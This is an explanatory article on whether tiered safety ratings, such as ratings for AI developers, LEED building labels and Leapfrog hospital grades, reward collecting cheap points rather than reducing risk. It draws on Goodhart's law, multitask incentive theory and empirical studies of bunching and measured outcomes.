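# Do Tiered Safety Ratings for AI Reward Collecting Points or Reducing Risk?

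## What is a tiered safety rating, and how can points be earned without lowering risk?

A tiered safety rating sorts companies, buildings, hospitals or products into a few ordered grades, such as Gold, four stars or C+, based on many separate checks. Governments, non-profit groups and industry bodies issue these ratings for green buildings, hospitals, nursing homes and cars, and several organisations now grade AI companies and AI systems in much the same way. A long-standing worry is that a company will look for the cheapest way to get the grade it wants, which may not reduce the risk.

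### How checks become a grade

Most tiered ratings start from a list of credits, each of which earns points when the rated party meets it. A credit can rest on a process measure, meaning what an organisation does or has written down (such as a hand-washing protocol), or on an outcome measure, meaning what happens (such as how many patients caught an infection). The rating's designers decide how many points each credit is worth and set thresholds, the point totals at which each tier begins. Some schemes also have prerequisites, which a party must meet to hold a tier however many points it has. The public often sees little more than the tier.

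England's star ratings for public health care worked this way. From 2001 the Department of Health gave each organisation a single summary score based on about 50 kinds of targets, as Bevan and Hood (2006) describe in *What's Measured Is What Matters*. Managers whose organisations scored badly ran a higher risk of losing their jobs. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* explains how ambulance services were scored. One key target was to reach 75% of the most urgent calls, known as category A, within eight minutes. A service that fell somewhat short on a key target took two penalty points, and one that fell far short took six. Four penalty points left a service with one star, and six or more left it with none. A single bad miss was therefore enough to put a service in the bottom tier, one star below a service with two moderate misses.

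Someone chose each of those numbers. The OECD and European Commission's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) reports that critics of combined scores object above all to the weights, which they see as arbitrary. In favour of combined scores, the handbook says that the public often finds one figure easier to read than many separate ones. But it warns that a combined score may hide serious failings on a single dimension if its builders are not open about how they made it. Simply adding up points makes this more likely, because extra points in one area make up for missing points in another.

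### Why publish so coarse a grade?

Tiered ratings are appealing partly because they are convenient. A buyer who knows little about a subject can still require a tier in a contract. Eijadi, Vaidya and colleagues note in *Introducing Comparative Analysis to the LEED System* that American governments named levels of LEED, the US green-building rating, in their requests for proposals. Regulators can also tie rewards to a tier. English ministers, for example, promised more autonomy to health organisations that performed well.

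Convenience does not fully explain coarse grades, because the certifier often has an exact score and withholds it. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) argue in *Coarse Grades* that more firms take part when grades are coarse. Suppose that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that each firm alone knows its own quality, and that applying for certification costs the equivalent of 0.4 on the same scale. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only firms above 0.8 apply. The rest do better by staying silent and letting buyers assume the silent group's average, which is 0.4. If the certifier instead publishes only a pass, with the pass mark at 0.5, passing raises buyers' estimate of a firm from 0.25 to 0.75. That gain of 0.5 exceeds the cost of applying, so every firm above the mark applies. Buyers know less about the best firms but much more about the middling ones, and the average squared error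 in their estimates falls from about 0.043 to about 0.021.

Real labels fit this account. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading data for 174 voluntary environmental labels in OECD countries, and only five of them gave exact grades or more than a few levels, whereas all five mandatory labels did. They also report that when the US Federal Trade Commission considered replacing the figures on its mandatory appliance label with stars, its tests showed that consumers learned most from exact energy costs. So the common defence of coarse grades, that ordinary readers cannot understand finer ones, looks weaker than the argument from participation.

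That argument doesn't carry over directly to safety, because the model assumes that each firm's quality is fixed and that the certifier measures it perfectly. People set up safety ratings largely in the hope that firms will change what they do, and the ratings count credits, which are only a stand-in for risk. Harbaugh and Rasmusen leave out of their model how grades affect a firm's investment in quality, and the trouble with safety ratings starts with that effect.

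### Two other things called tiers

Writing on AI policy uses the language of tiers and levels for two further purposes, and neither is a mark for safety.

A risk tier describes how dangerous a system could be. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines such tiers as categories of expected harm that fix in advance which safeguards apply to a system. Its sketch runs from "acceptable" through "risky" and "dangerous" to "unacceptable". A high risk tier brings a company duties rather than credit. A developer that wants to avoid expensive safeguards therefore has a reason to argue for a lower tier, whereas with a safety rating it would want a higher one.

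An assurance level describes how far to trust an audit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* and point out that an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The same model might be in a high risk tier, earn its maker a bad safety grade, and have an audit that establishes both findings with high assurance. Readers who see "level 3" or "top tier" in a company's announcement need to know which of these scales it refers to.

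### Gold for two units, or for eighteen

An invented rating for AI developers shows how points can fail to reflect reductions in risk. It has five credits and requires 7 points for Gold. Costs and risk removed are in arbitrary units.

| Credit | Points | Cost | Risk removed | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Sign pledges | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
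| Publish system prompts | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| External tests that can delay release | 3 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Secure the model weights | 4 | 12 | 20 | 3 |

A safety framework is a developer's written plan for handling dangerous abilities in its models. System prompts are the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

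One developer publishes a framework, signs the pledges and publishes its prompts. It earns 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 points at a cost of 2, removes 1.5 units of risk, and receives Gold. Another developer pays for external tests and secures its weights. It earns 3 + 4 = 7 points at a cost of 18, removes 30 units of risk, and also receives Gold. The second developer removes twenty times as much risk, but a buyer who sees only the label cannot tell. Publishing the point totals would not help in this case, since both are 7. The buyer would need to see which credits each developer earned.

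Publishing a system prompt on a web page takes some staff time, while even a limited outside audit of one AI system can be far more expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, loosely and with very high uncertainty, that such an audit, lasting from a few weeks to a few months, could cost $300,000 to $600,000. That excludes any money the developer loses if the findings delay a release.

The general rule is short. A firm that wants only the label buys credits in order of cost per point until it reaches the threshold. In symbols, if credit *i* has points *p*ᵢ, cost *c*ᵢ and risk removed *r*ᵢ, the firm looks for the set of credits with the smallest total *c* whose *p* add up to at least the threshold. The *r* column plays no part in the choice. Anyone could replace every figure in it with a zero and the firm would do exactly the same thing. (A firm cannot buy half a credit, so it may depart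 from strict order near the threshold to avoid paying for points it does not need. That changes which cheap credits it picks and does nothing to bring risk into the calculation.)

This is point-chasing, which means choosing actions by the points they earn per unit of cost rather than by the risk they remove. A firm that chooses inexpensive measures isn't necessarily point-chasing, because those measures may also reduce risk. Imagine a small developer that cares only about risk and has 2 units to spend. It can't afford external tests, so it spends 1.5 units publishing a framework and its system prompts. This removes 1.5 units of risk and leaves it with 5 points and no Gold rating. If it then spends the other 0.5 signing the pledges, it gets Gold but removes no more risk. The pledges are the clearest example on the list of cheap credit, a measure that costs little for the points it gives and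 lowers risk little or not at all. The framework was also inexpensive, but it did reduce risk.

The example does not predict how any real scheme would work. In it, the easy points and the useful measures are at opposite ends of the list, and the Gold threshold equals the total of the easy points. Different weights, a different threshold or a prerequisite would change the result.

### Why the problem keeps turning up

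Economists have known versions of this problem for decades. The best known is Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, who was writing about attempts to steer the British economy through the money supply. He observed that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once officials use it for control. Bevan and Hood attribute this to people changing their conduct when they know their data will be used to control them. The law is now usually quoted in a blunter form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

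That wording is too strong, because taken literally it would condemn every rating. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) works through a simple case in which the measure equals the goal plus a discrepancy, *M* = *G* + *ξ*. Let *M* be a safety score and *G* actual safety. If the discrepancies follow a bell curve, the law holds only very weakly, and a high score remains decent evidence of safety. If very large discrepancies are more common than equally large differences in actual safety, the law becomes strong, and among the top scores, a higher score goes with *less* safety. A rating can therefore remain useful despite a good deal of ordinary error, but not if a few parties can gain very many points for almost no safety, because those parties will make up much of the top tier.

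Even sensible designers can create a rating that awards points for things that don't lower risk. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four forms of Goodhart's law from earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant. In one form, the simple gap between the measure and the goal causes the problem. In another, the two diverge at extreme values, and in a third, someone sets out to game the measure. The fourth, which they call causal, best fits points earned without lowering risk. A measure and a goal may be correlated without the measure producing the goal, so improving the measure doesn't improve the goal. Suppose that, before any rating existed, careful AI developers tended to publish safety frameworks and careless ones did not. A designer could reasonably treat a framework as a sign of care and award points for it. Careless developers would then publish frameworks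 too, without needing to change anything else.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied a related problem, now known as the multitask problem, in which an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Their main example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder. Opponents expect them to drop curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing skills, which the test doesn't cover, to drill what it does. A factory that pays by the piece similarly risks getting more pieces of worse quality, or worn-out machines.

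The worker's problem has the same mathematical form as the developer's search for the lowest-cost way to earn Gold. The worker chooses efforts *t* across tasks, at a personal cost *C*(*t*). Those efforts bring the employer a benefit *B*(*t*), but the worker's pay depends on measured signals *μ*(*t*), which the employer rewards at rates *α*. So the worker picks the efforts that maximize *αμ*(*t*) − *C*(*t*). That expression leaves out *B*, just as the developer's calculation left out the risk removed. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the reward for one task should be weaker the harder it is to measure the other tasks that compete for the same attention. In some cases the best contract is a flat wage with no incentive pay. Similarly, a safety grade based only on what is easy to check could do more harm than having no grade.

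The result assumes that all tasks compete for one pool of effort. That is plausible for a teacher with a fixed number of lessons, but less obvious for an AI company in which policy staff write the framework and engineers guard the weights, because the writing may take almost nothing away from the guarding. In the five-credit example, the chaser uses only 2 units, which would not have secured much. Where tasks don't compete for effort, the harm comes from the label itself. A developer that already has Gold gets no further reward at that tier for the more demanding work, and its customers have a reason to stop asking about it.

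### Point-chasing, lying and getting better

Point-chasing differs from false reporting, in which a developer claims credit for, say, securing its weights when it has not secured them. The point-chaser did publish the framework and sign the pledges, and an inspector would confirm every line of its application. Another developer pays for external tests only because it wants the Gold label. Its motive is no nobler than the point-chaser's, but the tests take place and the risk falls, which is the purpose of a rating. Honest improvement of this kind is the best argument for having ratings, and any fair test of them must be able to detect it.

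Bevan and Hood use "gaming" for much of what goes wrong under targets, including "hitting the target and missing the point" and letting standards slip wherever no target applies. In one of their cases, English family doctors had a target to see patients within 48 hours. In 2005 a voter complained to the prime minister, Tony Blair, that in many places this meant nobody could book an appointment more than 48 hours ahead. Doctors could report accurate figures even though patients who wanted to arrange a visit for the following week were worse off.

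Bevan and Hood argue that when reports show an organisation has met its targets, an overseer who knows nothing of its motives cannot distinguish between four situations. Everything may be well. The measured work may be good while unmeasured work has become unacceptably bad. The organisation may have met the letter of the target but defeated its purpose. Or it may have missed the target and manipulated the data. The overseer needs evidence from outside the grade to tell these apart, and four kinds are useful.

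**Bunching** of scores at or just above a threshold, with few just below it, shows that the threshold is influencing behaviour. Bevan and Hood explain that those below the line push up to it, while those comfortably above it have a reason to let their performance fall towards it. They also recall the Soviet factory director who made sure to beat the plan by 5 per cent but never by 25, because planners based next year's target on this year's output. A rating that raises its thresholds whenever scores rise could give developers the same reason to hold back. But bunching cannot show whether risk fell. In the invented example, both developers score exactly 7, though one removed 30 units of risk and the other removed 1.5.

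**Points gained in cheap categories.** An investigator can break down the total to see where the points came from. Some early gains in cheap categories prove little, since a safety-minded firm on a tight budget would also start there. A stronger sign of collecting points is that a party fills the cheap categories, just clears the threshold and earns none of the costly, effective credits. To detect this pattern, an investigator needs the result for each credit and a rough, independent estimate of its cost and its effect on risk. Outsiders can't do this if a scheme publishes only the tier.

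A self-report is information that the rated party supplies and nobody else checks. If inspectors later find something different, the rated party probably reported falsely, though the two accounts can also differ because they cover different dates or use different definitions. Innocent explanations are harder to find when the self-reported parts of a grade rise steadily while the inspected parts stay the same. Comparing self-reports with inspections cannot identify a rated party that collects points without lowering risk but reports truthfully.

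Validation means checking whether parties with higher grades later cause less harm, and it comes closest to answering the question buyers care about. If grades are unrelated to later harm, the points are not tracking risk, but validation alone can't show whether the cause is point-chasing, false reporting or a badly chosen list of credits. It also requires enough harmful events to analyze. Infections and car crashes are common enough for statistics, but a rating meant to prevent rare disasters might run for years without a single event to test it against.

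A good validation result can also mislead, because careful organisations may be the first to earn high grades. The grades would then match outcomes at first even if the credits did nothing to reduce risk, and the match would fade as careless organisations learned to earn the same points. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* found that hospitals made their performance against a waiting-time target look better than it was, and that they became more skilled at this the longer the target was in place. This gives some reason to expect similar learning under a safety rating, so a rating that passes validation in its first year needs to be tested again several years later.

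## Did builders collect cheap LEED points instead of saving energy?

LEED, short for Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design, is the leading green-building rating in the United States. The non-profit US Green Building Council (USGBC) piloted it in 1998 and has revised it several times since. LEED is a good case for studying whether people collected points without doing what the points were meant to reward, because researchers can look up how many points a certified building earned and, where owners or cities release the figures, how much energy it later used.

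### How a building earns its label

A project must first meet LEED's prerequisites. Its design team then chooses among optional credits for the site, water, energy, materials and indoor environment, with a few more points for innovation. Under versions 2.0 to 2.2 of the rating for new buildings, released from 2000 to 2005, a project could earn up to 69 points. It needed 26 to be Certified, 33 for Silver, 39 for Gold and 52 for Platinum. The 2009 version raised the maximum to 110 and the thresholds to 40, 50, 60 and 80, which still apply.

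The USGBC checks builders' claims. Matisoff, Noonan and Mazzolini explain in *Performance or Marketing Benefits?* (2014) that a project manager submits documents for every credit, and that reviewers reject many credits at first. The team can then supply better evidence, appeal or drop the credit. Because reviewers may reject some credits, teams often aim for slightly more points than their target certification level requires.

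For a new building, though, the largest energy credit depends on a forecast. Engineers simulate the design and a version of it that only just meets a standard energy code, and the design earns more points the more it outperforms that version. Winters, Sigmon and Burt point out in *The LEED Plaque Unpacked* (2014) that a building's efficiency in use can differ from its designed efficiency. Equipment may be badly installed, and occupants may not behave as the model assumed.

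### Which points were cheap?

In 2002 Eijadi and colleagues, most of whom advised design teams on LEED, warned that owners who wanted the cheapest certification might game the points and spend less on energy efficiency. They sorted 64 of the 69 points in version 2.0 by cost, leaving out the five for innovation. They judged that 6 points came from standard practice, 28 took more design work but little construction spending, and 30 needed significant construction spending. The table combines the first two groups.

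| Category | Points | Little or no extra construction cost | Significant extra construction cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Water | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Energy and atmosphere | 17 | 2 | 15 |
| Indoor environment | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Materials | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Total | 64 | 34 | 30 |

Energy had more points than any other category, but nearly all of them were expensive to earn. The 34 inexpensive points were one more than Silver required, and 32 of them came from outside the energy category. No project could count on all 34, since some depend on the location or on having an old building to reuse. The consultants also used their own judgement to sort points by cost. Still, an owner looking for a cheap label had an obvious reason to look for points outside energy.

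Eijadi and colleagues also watched design teams on four projects sort the credits into easy, hard and impossible. The teams pursued the easy ones first and turned to the hard ones only if they needed them to reach their tier. This is very close to choosing the credits with the lowest cost per point first, but the sample was only four projects, and the observers were arguing for changes to the system.

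In some of their examples, the points are hard to justify. Teams planned outlets for electric vehicles to earn a point when neither the employer nor any employee had an electric vehicle. (Electric cars have since become common, so some of those outlets may now be in use.) Keeping 75% of an old building's structure and shell earned one point, the same as using salvaged or refurbished goods for 5% of the materials, although keeping the structure and shell saves more than half of a building's materials by weight.

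Other examples had more to do with the rules than with owners. In a simulated three-storey school, a reflective roof cut energy use by 2.4% in Phoenix and raised it slightly in Minneapolis. Sensors that adjust lighting and ventilation to a room's occupancy cut energy use by 13.2% in Phoenix and 20.3% in Minneapolis. The roof earned a point and also counted towards the main energy credit. The sensors could earn points for indoor comfort and air, but their energy savings did not count towards the energy credit, so an owner who followed the points would have had a reason to prefer the roof.

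Few prices are available for individual LEED items, but Eijadi and colleagues give one for commissioning, a prerequisite in which a specialist checks that the building's systems work as designed. Commissioning a $12 million building would cost about $120,000 and improve operating efficiency by 5% to 10%. They estimated that spending the same money directly on energy-saving measures could improve it by 20% to 30%. Compulsory items can therefore also draw money away from better uses.

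A National Academies review describes a 2010 survey by Kats of 170 green buildings, most of them LEED projects. Owners or their representatives reported a median extra cost of 1.5% for building green. The buildings that cost at most 2% extra included 29 Gold and 5 Platinum ones. A high tier could evidently be inexpensive, but these figures don't show whether the owners had found cheap points or cheap ways to save energy.

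### Did owners skip the energy credits?

For a time, many builders collected easy LEED points instead of saving energy. Winters and colleagues examined the credits of 9,026 new-construction projects in the United States. Until 2007, a project could reach any tier without earning any points from the main energy credit. Among projects that finished under version 2.1 that year, fewer than 20% of those in the lowest tier had earned the credit, as had only about half of the Platinum projects. Two of the three authors worked for the USGBC, which runs LEED, so the study is unlikely to be biased against it.

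The same paper reports that version 2.1 projects were designed to be 34% to 40% more efficient than the code required. But Trellis' *This deep dive into 10 years of LEED unearths surprises* adds that the average for that version covers only the buildings that earned the credit. It therefore leaves out the buildings that matter most for judging whether builders collected other points instead of saving energy.

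In 2007 the USGBC began to require at least two points from the energy credit, equal to a predicted saving of 14% for a new building. The 2009 version required projects to beat a stricter code by 10% before they earned any energy points, and 95% of projects in its lowest tier still earned some. With these rules, an owner could no longer get the label while ignoring energy, at least at the design stage.

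Owners also responded when the USGBC changed how many points a credit was worth. One credit rewards a plan for metering a building's major energy systems, so that its managers can find and fix waste. About 20% of projects earned it when it was worth one point. The 2009 version of LEED made it worth three, and the share roughly doubled. Better technology may have helped, as Winters and colleagues acknowledge. If the points were the main reason, the increase is evidence of point-chasing, since the plan had not become any more useful. It is also evidence that a rating can make point-chasing useful by giving more points to the measures that matter most.

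Later studies found little sign that owners avoided energy credits. *LEED and Energy Efficiency* (Mehdizadeh, Fischer and Celoza, 2014) examined Californian projects from after 2009 and found no bias against the credits that save the most energy. But California's building code was already demanding, so those credits may have added less cost there than elsewhere. *LEED-NC 2009 Silver to Gold Certified Projects in the US in 2012–2017* (Pushkar and Verbitsky) compared 913 Silver projects with 685 Gold ones in eight states. In six of those states, Gold and Silver projects differed more in energy points than in any other category. This is partly because energy offers 35 of the 110 points, so a team that needs ten more will often find them there. Still, the result wouldn't be expected if owners were collecting all the other points first.

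### 48 buildings at 38 points, 523 at 39

Matisoff and colleagues looked for bunching at the thresholds in 5,238 new-construction projects under versions 2.0 to 2.2.

| Tier and threshold | Buildings one point short | Buildings exactly at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Silver, 33 points | 66 | 494 |
| Gold, 39 points | 48 | 523 |
| Platinum, 52 points | 1 | 65 |

To estimate how the scores would have looked without tiers, they left out the scores nearest each threshold, fitted a smooth curve to the rest, and scaled it to the total number of projects. The curve predicts about 150 buildings at 38 points. At 39 points, it predicts 147 if they left out two scores on each side of a threshold and 205 if they left out one. As a check, they looked for a similar jump at 43 points, where no tier begins, and found none.

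The researchers conclude that almost 19% of projects scored higher than they would have without the labels. This is the total surplus of buildings at the lowest two scores in every tier, using the curve with one score set aside on each side. Setting aside two raises the total to about 27%, so the share depends a good deal on how one draws the curve. Non-profit owners also pushed up their scores, with a surplus of 21.9%, compared with 18.3% among for-profit owners.

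The large cluster of buildings at 39 points, the minimum for Gold, shows that owners cared about reaching Gold, but the last point was not necessarily worthless. It could have come from bike racks and showers or from making the building more efficient.

Matisoff and colleagues conclude that the labels led people to build greener buildings, and they attribute at least 1,570 to 4,190 extra points to the thresholds. By "greener" they mean a higher LEED score. They did not measure energy use, so their conclusion depends on how well LEED points reflect environmental benefits.

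Some of the surplus at 39 may also have come from owners who might have gone on to 43 but stopped early because Gold was already secure. The study's main table shows fewer buildings than the curve predicts at every score from 41 to 51, which is consistent with owners stopping early. This isn't conclusive, because the curve's total equals the real number of buildings, so any surplus at a threshold must be matched by a shortfall somewhere else. If many owners did stop early, the labels added fewer points overall than the study's estimate suggests.

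### One set of energy bills, two averages

The New Buildings Institute, a research group under contract to the USGBC, made the first large study of how much energy LEED buildings actually used. It gathered a year of data from 121 buildings and reported in 2008 that they used 25% to 30% less energy than the national average. According to the National Academies review, the savings rose with the tier, from 26% for Certified to 32% for Silver and 45% for Gold and Platinum together. If those figures had held up, they would have been good evidence that buildings in higher tiers used less energy.

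Critics objected that owners had volunteered the data, and that the institute had compared the median LEED building with the mean of the national stock. A few very heavy users raise a mean, so the comparison favoured LEED. Newsham and two colleagues at Canada's National Research Council reanalysed the 100 buildings with ordinary energy needs, excluding types such as laboratories and data centres. They paired each with a similar building from a national survey. On average, the LEED buildings used 18% to 39% less energy per unit of floor area, depending on how strictly the team matched them. But between 28% and 35% of them used more than the buildings they were paired with. The energy a building saved had little relationship to its tier or its number of energy credits.

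Scofield (2009), in *Do LEED-certified buildings save energy?*, replied that this average gives small and large buildings equal weight. Suppose a 10,000-square-foot office uses half the normal energy per square foot and a 90,000-square-foot office uses 10% more than normal. The average saving per building is 20%, but together the two offices use 4% more energy than normal because the large one has nine times the floor area.

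Something like this happened in the real data. On average, 35 LEED offices used 30% less energy per square foot than matching offices when each building counted equally. When Scofield weighted the buildings by floor area, the gap shrank to 4%, which could easily have been chance. Twelve of the 35 used more energy than their matches, and those twelve contained 68% of the floor space. Scofield also compared source energy, which includes the energy lost in generating electricity and delivering it to the building. On that basis, the gap was 3% for the 32 offices with enough data, which again could have been chance.

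Both averages are legitimate. Newsham's compares the typical LEED building with a similar one nearby. Scofield's reflects the buildings' total energy use, which matters more for the climate. The sample had only 35 offices, whose owners had all volunteered, so the failure to find a significant saving is weak evidence that there was none.

Much better data came from cities that require owners to report their energy use. *Energy and Greenhouse Gas Savings for LEED-Certified US Office Buildings* (2021) compared 551 LEED offices with about 3,600 other offices in ten cities, using data from 2016. The LEED offices used 11% less energy on site and 7% less source energy, and emitted 7% less greenhouse gas. Silver offices showed no significant energy saving. Gold offices did, but Platinum offices saved no more than Gold.

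The study also compared each building's energy points with its measured energy savings. The points explained less than 1% of the variation in savings for new buildings and 8% for existing ones. Owners skipping energy credits can't explain this weak relationship, because the comparison counted only energy points. An owner who chose credits solely to save energy could still have ended up with a building that saved very little. Part of LEED's problem was therefore that its energy points measured savings poorly, whether or not anyone was chasing points.

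### Sixty federal buildings, before and after

LEED buildings may have differed from other buildings before they were certified, which makes it hard to tell how much energy certification saved. Clay, Severnini and Sun (2021), in *Does LEED Certification Save Energy?*, reduced this problem by following the same buildings over time. They studied 60 existing buildings, mostly offices and courthouses, that the US government owned, renovated and had LEED-certified. They matched each one with five uncertified federal buildings similar in size and earlier energy use, then compared how energy use changed in the two groups. If a certified building cut its use by 20% while similar uncertified ones cut theirs by 17%, they would attribute only the difference of 3 percentage points to LEED.

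Clay and colleagues estimate that certification changed energy use by −3.0%, with a range from −12.0% to +6.0%. That range includes both a useful saving and a small increase, but not the 25% to 30% saving that the New Buildings Institute had reported. Energy use fell across federal buildings, including the renovated ones, from about 2010, under government-wide orders to save energy, but it did not clearly fall more in the certified buildings than in the rest.

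The scores in separate categories were more informative than the certificate. Buildings with an energy score one standard deviation higher (roughly, the typical distance from the average) used 12.6% less energy after certification. For a building of 400,000 square feet, that would save about $100,000 a year. A water score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6.3% *more* energy use. The paper attributes this to limited renovation budgets, since money spent on taps and irrigation is not available for heating and cooling. If so, this is a literal case of the multitask problem, because the tasks compete for the same money.

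The evidence for a budget trade-off is only suggestive. Some water-saving equipment, such as automatic sensors, uses electricity. About half of the buildings had data on water use, and in those, a higher water score was not associated with a statistically detectable fall in water use. The scores were also not assigned at random, so managers who earned many energy points may have been more determined to save energy in other ways.

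These findings are hard to reconcile with the study of ten cities, in which energy points predicted almost nothing. The method may explain part of the difference, since Clay and colleagues could compare each building with its own past. The buildings may also explain part of it, since more than half of the 60 used LEED's rating for existing buildings, and most of the 60 had a period of collecting data on actual performance before certification. Energy use rose after that period ended, which would fit with managers relaxing once they had the certificate, but the rise was small enough to be chance.

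Sixty buildings were too few to compare the tiers, so the study can't show whether Gold renovations saved more energy than Silver ones. But it gives people who mainly want lower energy bills a good reason to ask for the energy score as well as the label.

### Energy was never the only aim

Defenders of LEED can fairly reply that it rates more than energy use. When Eijadi and colleagues were writing, the USGBC's stated mission was to promote buildings that are environmentally responsible, profitable and healthy. These aims can conflict, since making a building more comfortable may use more energy. A study that looks only at energy will miss the benefit when an owner pays for cleaner indoor air instead of thicker insulation.

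A 2010 study described in the National Academies review offers some evidence of such benefits. It covered 22 green federal buildings, 13 of them LEED-certified. On average, the buildings used 11% less water than the government's baseline, and their occupants were 27% more satisfied than those in a comparison database. The sample was small and not all the buildings were LEED-certified, so the study can't show how much the rating contributed.

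The reply works less well for buyers who specifically wanted energy savings. In 2010 the federal government announced a $5.55 billion plan to save energy in its buildings, but it relied on LEED and a similar rating called Green Globes instead of Energy Star, a government label that concentrates on energy. Energy accounts for just over 30% of LEED's points. Winters and colleagues themselves say that LEED's mixture of required and optional credits makes it impossible to predict even general energy savings with much certainty. An agency that asks for "LEED Silver" leaves most of the choice about energy to the design team, so it has little basis for calling it gaming if the team spends the money on saving water instead.

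### What Platinum has required since 2025

The latest version, LEED v5, came out in 2025 and takes some of that choice away at the top. Before then, a project that met all the prerequisites and reached 80 points was Platinum. Malin and Melton (2024), in *LEED v5*, reported from the first public draft that 80 points would no longer be enough. A presentation from Montgomery College (2025) lists what a new building now needs as well:

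- It must earn all 5 points for electrification, which means burning no fuel on site except in emergency systems.
- It must earn at least 8 points for energy efficiency. CAGBC's *LEED v5 BDC Fact Sheet* (2025) shows that the credit offers 10.
- Renewable energy must cover 100% of the energy it uses on site.
- It must cut embodied carbon, the emissions from producing and assembling its materials, by 20%.

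A team that wants Platinum can no longer make up for weak energy efficiency with points for the site or the indoor environment. But new buildings still earn efficiency points for a better design, and Malin and Melton note that the draft made those points easier to earn without running an energy simulation. If they predict real savings as poorly as the earlier points did, requiring eight of them will achieve less than it appears to.

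Below Platinum, a new building can still, in principle, be certified without earning any optional energy points. The energy category offers 33 of the 110 available points, which leaves 77 elsewhere, and Gold still requires 60. A project that reached Gold this way would have to earn most of the points in the other categories. It would also have to meet the prerequisites, which include minimum energy efficiency and a plan for reducing carbon emissions.

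Evidence on the effect of v5 will take years to gather, because large buildings take years to finish and several years of energy bills must follow. The 2009 version did not reach 20 million square feet of certified new construction a year until 2012. The nearest precedent is the 2007 rule, after which nearly every project earned energy points, but that was a change in designs rather than in measured energy use.

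Project scores should provide useful evidence sooner. If many projects pass 80 points but remain Gold because they miss one of Platinum's new energy and carbon requirements, they would have earned Platinum under the old system without meeting it. If many scores fall just above 60, some owners may have decided that Platinum had become too expensive and aimed for Gold.

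## Did hospitals earn better safety grades without safer care?

Hospitals are better than green buildings for testing whether grades reflect actual performance, because infections, falls and deaths happen often enough to count every year. One prominent American grade comes from the Leapfrog Group, a non-profit that employers founded in 2000 to push hospitals towards safer care. Leapfrog has run a voluntary hospital survey since 2001, and since 2012 it has also given most general hospitals a letter from A to F, which it updates every spring and autumn. Until 2026 hospitals could get a letter whether or not they answered the survey, so Leapfrog had to decide how to score those that didn't, and that decision led to a court case.

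### What goes into the letter

Half of the grade comes from outcome measures, such as falls and infections, and half from process measures, such as whether doctors order drugs through a computer that catches mistakes. The data come from Leapfrog's survey and from the federal agency that runs Medicare, the insurance programme for older Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2026) examined the method at trial and counted 22 measures, 12 of which rely first on the survey. The Leapfrog Group's *Frequently Asked Questions About The Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grade* gives the number as over 30.

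In autumn 2024 the weights depended on whether a hospital had answered.

| Part of the grade | Hospital that answered the survey | Hospital that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measures | 50% | 50% |
| Process measures from Medicare data | 15% | 19% |
| Four process measures from the survey | 24% | 31%, with scores that Leapfrog could fill in |
| Three "safe practices" from the survey | 11% | Left out |

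Leapfrog puts the measures on a common scale by subtracting the average from a hospital's result on each measure and dividing by the standard deviation. It then weights these scores and adds them up. According to The Leapfrog Group (2026), the average hospital scores about 3.0 overall, and scores run from about 1.2 to 3.9.

Leapfrog at first graded hospitals on a curve. Under its 2013 rules, the top quarter of hospitals got an A, the next quarter got a B, and only hospitals more than three standard deviations below the mean got an F (Hwang, Derk and colleagues, 2014, *Hospital patient safety grades may misrepresent hospital performance*). More recently, Leapfrog has kept the same cut-offs from one release to the next. In autumn 2026, hospitals needed a score of at least 3.202 for an A, and those below 1.837 got an F (Castro, 2026, *Map Shows the Worst States to End up in Hospital*).

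Hospitals can see their own scores to four decimal places, so they know how far they are from the next letter grade. In spring 2026 the University of Virginia's hospital got a B with a score of 3.18. The Cavalier Daily's *University Medical Center nears top safety grade, looks to improve in November* (2026) put it 0.02 short of an A. Builders who were similarly close to the next LEED level found another point. Leapfrog has the scores that would show whether hospitals bunch just above 3.2, the cutoff for an A.

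### Full marks for having a hand-washing policy

*Dissecting Leapfrog* (Smith, Reichert and Ameling, 2017) provides the clearest evidence that hospitals could score well without being safer. At the time, the Leapfrog survey asked hospitals about eight "Safe Practices". Just over half of the hospitals in the study answered, and their answers made up nearly a quarter of their grades. The researchers compared these answers with data that hospitals must report to Medicare and found no consistent relationship between the practice scores and infections, pressure ulcers or falls.

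More than half of the hospitals that completed the survey reported perfect performance on every practice, according to the University of Michigan's *Honesty may not be the best policy for hospital safety grades*. The wording of the questions helps explain this. To do well on hand hygiene, a hospital had to report that it had certain protocols, but the survey did not ask how often staff washed their hands.

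Most hospitals had the same perfect score for these practices, so the score can't explain why some had more infections than others. A measure on which nearly everyone gets full marks is called "topped out." This can happen because the measure worked and everybody adopted the practice, or because the practice was easy to put in writing, and the survey could not distinguish between the two. None of this means that the hospitals lied or that hand-washing protocols are useless.

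Smith and colleagues also simulated the grades that hospitals that skipped the survey would have received if they had answered it. They kept each hospital's infection rates the same and gave it low, average or perfect practice scores. Hospitals with less than perfect scores would probably have received a lower grade than they got by skipping the survey, even if they were good at preventing infections.

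The common scale divides each hospital's distance from the average by the standard deviation, so a small shortfall can count as much as a large one when almost every other hospital has a perfect score. Suppose nine hospitals out of ten score 100 on a practice and the tenth honestly reports 80. The average is 98 and the standard deviation is 6. Each of the nine gets (100 − 98) / 6 = +0.33, while the tenth gets (80 − 98) / 6 = −3. If the tenth hospital had reported 95 instead, the average would be 99.5 and the standard deviation 1.5, and it would still get −3.

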